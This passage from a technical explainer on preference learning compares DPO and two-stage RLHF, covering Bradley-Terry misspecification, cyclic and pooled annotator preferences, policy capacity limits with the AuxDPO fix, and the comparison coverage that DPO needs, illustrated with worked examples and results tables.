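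Since annotators disagree, even the best predictor has a positive loss. The useful quantity is the excess loss, meaning the amount by which a predictor's loss exceeds this minimum. For one pair with predicted probability $q = \sigma(u)$, the excess is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability $p$ and one with probability $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

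### From loss to accuracy

A low loss would be of limited interest if it didn't also make the predictor pick the right response. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this with what they call contextual preference accuracy: the probability that the predictor picks the same response as the annotator, with half credit for ties. On a pair with $p = 0.7$ nobody can do better than 70%. Write $P(f)$ for the accuracy of a predictor $f$, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ for its loss, and $P^*$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the best possible values. Then

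$$P^* - P(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}$$

The proof first bounds the lost accuracy on each pair. If $p$ and $q$ are on the same side of 1/2, the predictor makes the best choice and loses no accuracy. If they are on opposite sides, it picks the response that most annotators reject and loses $|2p-1|$ in accuracy. That is twice the distance from $p$ to 1/2, so it is at most $2|p-q|$ because 1/2 lies between $p$ and $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2$, so the lost accuracy on the pair is at most the square root of twice its excess loss. The same bound holds for the averages over pairs because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

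An excess loss of 0.01 only guarantees that accuracy drops by at most 14 percentage points, and lowering that bound to 1.4 points requires an excess loss of 0.0001. The bound can't be tightened much. If $p = 0.6$ and the predictor outputs slightly less than 0.5, accuracy drops by 20 points at an excess loss of 0.0201, where the bound is 20.1 points. However, a large excess loss does not imply a drop in accuracy. A predictor that outputs 0.99 for pairs with $p = 0.7$ has an excess loss of 0.78 and loses no accuracy.

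The result is a form of surrogate consistency, meaning that minimising a tractable loss also minimises the error rate. Statisticians proved this kind of result for yes-or-no classification two decades ago, and Wills and colleagues claim only the application to DPO as new. They call the bound a calibration inequality, but "calibration" here doesn't mean that a fitted model's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.

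### What the accuracy means for a policy

In DPO, $u$ is the implicit reward gap, which is positive exactly when

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi(y'|x)} > \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}$$

So the accuracy measures how often training has shifted the odds between two responses towards the one the annotator prefers.

Accuracy doesn't measure which of the two responses the policy is more likely to write, and both can lose probability to a third that nobody has judged. Wills and colleagues therefore warn that high accuracy does not show that the generated text has improved.

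Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far the policy has shifted from the reference policy. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a policy with implicit rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 has perfect accuracy because it orders every pair correctly, yet it is almost identical to the reference policy. Getting the optimal policy requires the values of the log-odds, not just their signs.

### When scores can represent the preferences

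Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and an unrestricted predictor can choose a separate log-odds for each. A model with one score per response has only nine free numbers, since adding a constant to all ten scores changes nothing. The remaining log-odds then follow from those nine. For any three responses the gaps must cancel:

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0$$

Conversely, if the annotators' log-odds add up to zero around every triangle, one can construct the scores by setting any one response's score to zero and giving every other response a score equal to its log-odds against the first.

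Pukdee and colleagues start from how the data came about. Suppose that for each prompt, someone draws the winning response from a distribution $p_+$ and the losing response from another distribution $p_-$, independently of each other. The triple "$y$ beat $y'$" then turns up with probability $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$ and the reverse with probability $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that $y$ is the winner when the two appear together:

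$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a difference of two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}$$

A response has a high score if it is common among winners and rare among losers. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse: whenever scores can represent a set of preference probabilities, some process of this independent kind would produce those probabilities.

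The pairs of strong-model and weak-model responses used for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come close to this design. Under this design, the Bradley-Terry model holds by construction, without any annotator. But the score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, which measures quality only where the strong model's tendencies are good. If the weak model is also the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is $p_- \times p_+/p_-$, which is the strong model.

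The formula for the score is wrong when the draws are not independent. Suppose annotators only compare A with B and choose A 73% of the time. A makes up 73% of the winners and 27% of the losers, so its log-ratio is about 1 and B's is about −1. The gap between them is about 2, but the true log-odds of choosing A over B is about 1. Dependence can also cause the Bradley-Terry model itself not to hold. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of data where someone writes each chosen response by editing the rejected one.

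### What the fit finds when no scores work

Pukdee and colleagues rewrite the loss of a score model in a form that covers this case. For a single prompt it is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y,y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big)$$

where $p(y,y')$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, $w(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair, and $C$ doesn't depend on the scores. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the annotators' preferences, with distance measured by KL divergence. Mathematicians call this a projection. Pairs that annotators compare often count for more.

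Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. These preferences give a consistent order, with A first and C last, but the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit them exactly. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to log-odds of 0.847. Log-odds add under the model, so the first two preferences imply log-odds of 1.695 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.845 rather than 0.7.

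By symmetry the best scores have the form $s$, 0 and $-s$. With equal weights, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives $\sigma(s) + \sigma(2s) = 1.4$, so $s = 0.576$.

| Pair | Annotators | Best fit, equal weights | Best fit, A and C compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| A over C | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The fit underestimates the two neighbouring pairs and overestimates the outer one. When annotators compare A with C much more often, the estimate for that pair becomes nearly right, but the estimates for the others get worse. The annotators' preferences are the same in both columns, so the fitted scores here depend partly on how often they compare each pair.

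More data does not remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic comparisons of 16 items, first with Bradley-Terry preferences and then with preferences altered so that no scores fit them exactly. The best-fitting scores were the same in both cases, and after 131,072 comparisons the learned scores were close to them in both. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the Bradley-Terry case and 6.6 in the other.

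### Triangle-curl

To measure how far a set of preferences is from having scores, Wills and colleagues add up the log-odds around a triangle. Write $f^*(y,y')$ for the preference log-odds of $y$ against $y'$. They draw three responses independently, square the sum and average over draws:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big]$$

This triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. The definition requires finite log-odds, so it excludes pairs on which annotators are unanimous.

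In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $0.847 + 0.847 - 0.847 = 0.847$. With three equally likely responses, three independent draws are all different with probability $\tfrac{2}{9}$, and any triangle with a repeated response contributes zero. So $\mathcal{I} = \tfrac{2}{9} \times 0.847^2 = 0.16$.

The triangle-curl then bounds the lowest excess loss that a class of score functions can reach:

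$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{lowest excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\,\inf_{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s - \Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}$$

Here $s^*$ scores each response by its average log-odds of winning against a random opponent, and $\Delta_s$ is the gap between two responses' scores under $s$. The term with $\Delta_s$ is zero if the class contains $s^*$. The lower bound also requires all true and predicted probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

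Both bounds come from the curvature of the logistic loss, $q(1-q)$. This is at most 1/4, so an error of size $e$ in the log-odds raises the loss by at most $e^2/8$. Under the extra condition, the curvature is at least $\delta^2$, so the error raises the loss by at least $\delta^2 e^2/2$. The scores $s^*$ are the least-squares fit to the log-odds, and their mean squared error is $\mathcal{I}/3$. Substituting this for $e^2$ gives the constants 1/24 in the upper bound and 1/6 in the lower bound.

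For the three responses, with $\delta = 0.24$, the bounds are 0.0015 and 0.0066. The actual excess is 0.0056. (It is 0.0084 per real comparison, but a third of the pairs in this set-up contain the same response twice and cost nothing.)

### Why a larger network does not help

A network that assigns a score to each response produces score gaps that sum to zero around every triangle of responses, whatever its size or weights. For simple feed-forward networks, Wills and colleagues prove that as depth and width grow, the $\Delta_s$ term in the upper bound shrinks to zero, but the triangle-curl term does not change. If they also cap the scores and keep the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1, the lower bound holds for networks of every size. A network too small to represent the best scores has an additional error, which more capacity reduces.

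*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that a richer model can even make one part of the problem worse. The paper splits the excess loss into an embedding loss, which arises when the model can't distinguish two responses, and an agreement cost, which arises when no scores fit the preferences among the responses it can distinguish. In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle: $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, each with probability 2/3. A model that can't distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$ must give them equal scores. A model that distinguishes all three can't fit the cycle with any scores, and its best fit gives all three the same score. Both models predict 1/2 for every pair and have an excess loss of 0.057, which is all embedding loss in the first model and all agreement cost in the second.

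Dong and colleagues extended the result to DPO and tested it on synthetic data and on real preferences, including ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. When each larger set of features contains the smaller one, a model doesn't have to use the added features, so the lowest achievable loss never goes up. The minimum must therefore come from something other than the split itself, such as imperfect fitting or the limits their theorem places on the reward gaps.

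### When annotators disagree

Preference datasets usually pool many people's judgments, and the pooled judgments can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if nobody disagrees about the order. The example with 0.7 for every pair arises if 40% of the judgments come from people who always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the other 60% come from people who guess.

Disagreement among annotators can make the group's preferences cyclic, even when each annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The group therefore has no best response, a result known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

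*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how the fitted scores rank responses. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the model can assign any score to each response, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against all the others, known in voting theory as the Borda count.

When the loss is at its minimum, the predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. In the worked example, A wins an average of 1.4 out of two comparisons, and the fitted model predicts $0.64 + 0.76 = 1.40$. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against every common opponent, so it must also have the higher average win rate.

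The average win rate measures how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the rest. Its average value is +1.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons with an answer worth 0 to everyone, so training removes it.

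The ranking agrees with average utility when the differences between people's utilities and the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. But in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to come first can help by voting against A's closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other response.

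Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on Anthropic's public preference data. Raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the model's input doesn't include which standard applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

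### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be for the average user. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b\,(u(y)-u(y')))$. A large $b$ means users choose reliably. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. They compare policies that stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy.

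Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

This is because a user who strongly prefers one response can at most choose it every time, so a few users who strongly prefer one response and many who weakly prefer the other can produce exactly even win rates. If users pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $b$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

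DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent in this analysis, and neither reaches the limit. Without a constraint on the KL divergence, their distortion is at least about $b$ for large $b$ and at most the square of the limit, which is 5.5 in the same example. Their distortion can grow exponentially in $b$ when the KL divergence is constrained.

The exponential case involves three responses. Response $c$ is popular and appears in nearly all comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Response $a$ has a small value for most users, while $b$ is worthless to everyone except a tiny minority who love it. Both usually lose to $c$. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does. Since almost all of the data concern $c$, $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. The KL constraint keeps the policy from moving to $c$, so it moves to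 $b$ instead, which is worse than $a$ for nearly everyone.

This example arises only when the compared responses are very different from what the reference policy generates. In DPO's intended procedure, the pairs are sampled from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case. Public datasets built from other models' responses can contain comparisons as different from the reference policy's responses as the example requires.

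### Whether scores are good enough

A score model may still do well on ordinary data. In the worked example, the best fit gets all three probabilities wrong but every ordering right, so it loses no accuracy. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policy gives 99.7% of the probability to A, the response that beats both others. Dong and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who showed that when each comparison has a single annotator, RLHF follows majority preferences and picks a response that beats all others if one exists.

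The objections mostly concern worst cases, and how much they matter in practice depends on how large the triangle-curl is in real preference data. Wills and colleagues list estimating it as future work. Until someone estimates it, it seems reasonable to trust the fitted scores where annotators broadly share a standard, and to be more careful where a dataset mixes different standards or a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

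Researchers can also give up scores. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work assumes a score-based model even though real preferences may contain cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer, so its log-odds don't have to sum to zero around a cycle of three responses. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. When three equally common types of annotator produce a cycle, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. A policy that maximises a fitted reward would switch entirely to one response if the balance between the types shifted slightly, although a KL penalty would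 soften this. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, the Nash method reaches the 2.34 limit, with or without a KL constraint and however the pairs are sampled. But the algorithm of Munos and colleagues has to generate new responses throughout training and have the preference model judge them, which is less simple than fitting a classifier to a fixed set of pairs.

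## What happens when the language model cannot represent the reward?

DPO's derivation optimizes over all probability distributions over responses, but a real network can produce only some of them. A prompt has vastly more possible responses than a model has weights. The model computes every probability from those same weights, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of many others. Even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the network may have no setting of its weights whose implicit reward matches theirs. Wills and colleagues distinguish this problem from the problem of preferences that no score can represent.

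### The nearest reward the network can express

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO does in this situation. The implicit rewards that the network can produce by changing its weights form a set $\mathcal{R}^\beta$. If there are $m$ combinations of prompt and response, a reward function is a point in $m$-dimensional space, and $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ is a curved surface in that space with at most as many dimensions as the network has weights.

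With unlimited preferences from a true reward $r^*$, DPO makes the same KL projection as any other score model, with each pair weighted by the number of times annotators compared it, but the result must lie on the surface of rewards the language model can represent. If the surface contains $r^*$ or an equivalent reward, the minimum KL divergence is zero and DPO finds the optimal policy whatever the counts are. Otherwise DPO returns the nearest point on the surface, and the counts determine which point is nearest. A reward can predict nearly the same preferences as $r^*$ for the most common comparisons and still correspond to a policy with low expected reward.

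### A failure with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues show this with one prompt and three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. It starts at $t = 0$, where all three are equally likely. A positive $t$ makes $y_1$ the most likely response, and a negative $t$ does the same for $y_2$, which has the highest reward. The policy cannot make both of them more likely than $y_3$.

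No value of $t$ reproduces all the true reward gaps:

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of $\beta t$ that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ minus $y_2$ | −1 | $2\beta t$ | −0.5 |
| $y_1$ minus $y_3$ | 1 | $\beta t$ | 1 |
| $y_2$ minus $y_3$ | 2 | $-\beta t$ | −2 |

At the start the classifier predicts 1/2 for every pair. Each comparison then pulls on $\beta t$ in proportion to how far the annotators' true probability is from 1/2 and how fast the implicit gap changes. Adding up these pulls gives the slope of the log-likelihood:

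$$-0.462\,n_{12} + 0.231\,n_{13} - 0.381\,n_{23}$$

Suppose annotators compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times. The slope is $-2.3 + 11.6 - 1.9$, or about $+7.3$, so training raises $t$. In most of the data $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and this policy can fit that only by making $y_2$ less likely. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the slope is about $-6.1$, so training lowers $t$ and makes $y_2$ more likely.

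Gopalan and colleagues report the final results of several methods. They subtract 1 from every reward, which changes no preference and gives the starting policy an expected reward of 1. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty when chosen responses become less likely. AuxDPO is the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose.

| Counts $n_{12}, n_{23}, n_{13}$ | Method | $t$ | Probabilities of $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | Expected reward |
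|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.969 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPOP | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.969 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

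With the skewed counts, DPO makes the best of the three responses the least likely, and the policy is worse than before training. Noise and poor optimisation don't explain this, because the analysis uses the annotators' exact probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss. Neither does poor coverage, because the starting policy gives each response a probability of 1/3.

This result depends on the skewed counts, though. If both responses came from the uniform reference policy, as they are meant to in DPO, each pair would appear equally often and training would move in the right direction.

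### What two-stage RLHF does in the same setting

Suppose the explicit reward model can give each of the three responses its own score. With enough data, it recovers the true reward gaps from either set of counts. The second stage then chooses the $t$ that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. Since $t = 0$ gives the starting policy and has no penalty, the chosen policy cannot have a lower expected reward than the starting policy.

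For large $\beta$ the policy stays close to where it started, and Gopalan and colleagues approximate the objective there. They treat expected reward as a straight line in the weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic. If $g$ is the slope of expected reward at the starting weights $\theta_0$, the best weights are approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}F^{\dagger} g$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much KL divergence a small change in the weights causes, and $F^\dagger$ is its (pseudo-)inverse. The formula describes a natural gradient step, which increases reward as much as possible for a given KL divergence. It does not contain pair counts. In the example, $g = -1/3$ and $F = 2/3$, so $t \approx -0.5/\beta$.

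DPO's result with equal counts, $-0.43$ at $\beta = 1$, is close to this value because the logistic loss behaves like squared error when reward gaps are small. A squared-error fit to pairs sampled from the reference policy gives exactly the natural gradient step. The remaining difference comes from the curvature of the logistic function, since gaps of 1 and 2 are not small.

### AuxDPO

The natural gradient step depends on the reward only through the slope $g$, so many different rewards lead to the same step. In the example, one can change the reward of $y_3$ by any amount, or add the same amount to $y_1$ and $y_2$, without changing $g$. AuxDPO uses this freedom. It adds a trainable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response, so the score gap for a pair becomes

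$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

and it allows only offsets that leave $g$ unchanged. The shifted rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express with $\beta t = -0.5$, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is a permitted offset. AuxDPO can therefore fit every comparison exactly, and the pair counts no longer pull the policy in different directions.

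The guarantee holds only for large $\beta$, where the policy hardly moves, whereas practitioners often set $\beta$ near 0.1 and want the policy to change a good deal. In the example, the approximation is close at $\beta = 10$, giving $t = -0.050$ when the exact answer is $-0.053$. The published results match $\beta = 1$, where the approximation is already rough. Solving the KL-regularised objective exactly at that value gives $t \approx -1.0$ and an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but only half as far as it should.

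A second difficulty arises because the theory gives an offset to every possible response, but an implementation can only store offsets for the responses in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues note that a network usually has far more weights than the dataset has pairs. If the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, the only permitted offsets are zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty computed on each batch and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Their experiments on large models therefore test a looser method than the one they analysed.

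The three-response example is less typical of full fine-tuning because of the same imbalance between weights and pairs. A large network can often fit all its training pairs, so it doesn't have to fit one comparison worse to fit another better, as a policy with a single weight does. The large network's limits are more likely to matter for responses outside the data. The example is closer to methods that train only a small part of the network.

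### AuxDPO on language models

Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In one setting they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset, and tested on benchmarks the model had not trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how often the model's own answers were correct on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions:

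| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Another measure was accuracy, or how often each model gave a chosen response a higher score than a rejected one. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, training the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback raised accuracy by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO, relative to the model before training. For the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro.

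AuxDPO beat DPO and two variants on these benchmarks. Its advantage was particularly clear when the researchers froze most of the network, which fits the explanation that DPO suffers from limited capacity. But they did not run two-stage RLHF on any of the language models, so the results don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF policy. AuxDPO also needed more memory to train the 8-billion-parameter model, about 82 GiB on six of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

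### Does skipping the reward model cost performance?

Two-stage RLHF avoided the failure in the example because its reward model could express more than its policy could. If the reward model could only produce scores of the form $(s, -s, 0)$, it would learn $s = 0.40$ from the skewed counts. The second stage would then find the optimal policy for that reward, which is the same bad policy that DPO found.

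*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and both stages find their exact optimum, two-stage training returns the same policy as direct training on the pairs. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the network can represent the best unrestricted policy. The reward model's judgments of new responses also add no information about human preferences beyond what was already in the comparisons it learned from.

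Yet two-stage training did better in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. One version ran DPO directly on human comparisons. For the two-stage version, they fitted an explicit reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries. Both versions used the same optimiser, settings and number of gradient steps. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller fractions of the human data. The second stage also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human judgments.

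Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Adding prompts until the second stage had nearly three times as much data barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that fresh samples simply make optimisation easier. The second stage also improved the DPO policy when they used only pairs sampled from the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o, which is evidence against the idea that the gap arises because reward models benefit more than policies from varied training data. Both versions used the same KL penalty, so it couldn't explain the gap.

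They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and the second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Explicit reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards.

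If this is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With summaries of only two words, the second stage raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other task, the true reward was a summary's word overlap with a human-written reference, so a judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Here the second stage gave no improvement, even though the policy had not reached its ceiling. Another round of DPO on the original pairs still raised the score slightly.

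These are good tests because the explanation predicted their outcome. But they cover one kind of task, and the researchers did not directly measure the complexity of a reward or a policy. They claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation also predicts that the gap will close with enough human data, but they did not see it close at the dataset sizes they tried.

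### When each method has the advantage

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares the methods when the reward model, the policy or both have too little capacity. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and scores each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| | Reward model can match the true reward | Reward model cannot |
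|---|---|---|
| **Policy can match the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage RLHF at least as good | Either can win, equal if both express the same rewards |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too weak. This could happen when developers use a small reward model to save money. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. A weak reward model loses information that a large policy could have learned directly from the preference pairs.

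They also study a version of DPO in which annotators keep labelling fresh samples from the current policy. When only the policy is too weak, DPO can still perform worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to close the gap. When the policy and the reward model are both too weak and can express the same rewards, DPO with fresh labels can outperform two-stage RLHF, whose reward model learned from the original pairs alone.

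Shi and colleagues expect a DPO policy to run out of capacity before a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score complete responses, while the policy has to assign a probability to each possible next token after every partial response, and that probability depends on what the reference policy is likely to write after the token. In the earlier example with "No", "Yes, later" and "Yes, now", the first token "Yes" had a log-ratio of 0.496. If the reference policy continued "Yes" with "now" only 10% of the time instead of 40%, the rewards would not change but the log-ratio would fall to 0.420.

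This can also make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. An estimator that fits a reward with few relevant features has an error of order $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the first token's value also depends on what may follow, and that dependence involves many features. With $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, the reward estimator needs about 69 comparisons for every 1,000 that DPO needs, ignoring constants.

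The proof establishes an advantage for reward learning only under narrow conditions. DPO's lower bound applies only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, which is a million comparisons here. The low error for reward learning comes from an estimator that strictly limits the number of features and takes a lot of computation. An estimator that needs less computation has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.008 at a million comparisons. This is larger than $d/n$, which is 0.001, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for that estimator. Developers normally fit reward models with the plain logistic loss, without either estimator's restriction.

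Small-scale experiments agree with the theory. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than the version of DPO with fresh labels. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. DPO also did better when they weakened both, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 human comparisons, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

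### Comparisons on larger models

Shi and colleagues cite studies of larger models with conflicting results. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once they had tuned it with large batches and a slowly updated reference model. Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF with a good reward model could beat DPO. As evidence for DPO, Shi and colleagues cite the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues (2023), and suggest that PPO lost there because its reward model was weak. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward. PPO may have failed to find the best policy, a possibility the theory excludes by assuming perfect optimisation.

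More recent work supports adding a reward model even when DPO is still the optimiser. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, in which an explicit preference model evaluates new samples between rounds, consistently beats DPO on a fixed dataset. Changing the loss has had smaller effects. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), Llama 3 8B won 25.2% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when trained with a modified DPO, and 24.6% with ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the modified version was 3.7 points ahead.

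Drawing on the 2024 comparisons, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends PPO mainly when the preference data cover too few kinds of response or the model needs to explore beyond them. It puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times the usual amount. Ivison and colleagues found that better preference data improved performance by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved it by 2.5%. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on better preference data first.

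## Which comparisons does the method need?

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset. In the earlier three-response example, "No", "Yes, later" and "Yes, now" have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose annotators compare only "No" with "Yes, later". At $\beta = 1$ the loss is lowest for any policy that writes "Yes, later" 1.63 times as often as "No", however much probability goes to "Yes, now". These three policies therefore have the same loss:

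| | "No" | "Yes, later" | "Yes, now" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes "Yes, now" | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.000 | 0.62 |
| Optimal policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 |
| Mostly writes "Yes, now" | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | 1.86 |

If "Yes, now" were an insult with a reward of −5, the last policy would have an expected reward of −4.4 and still fit the data perfectly. The proof that DPO finds the optimal policy requires the classifier to match the annotators on every pair, and here it matches them on one of the three.

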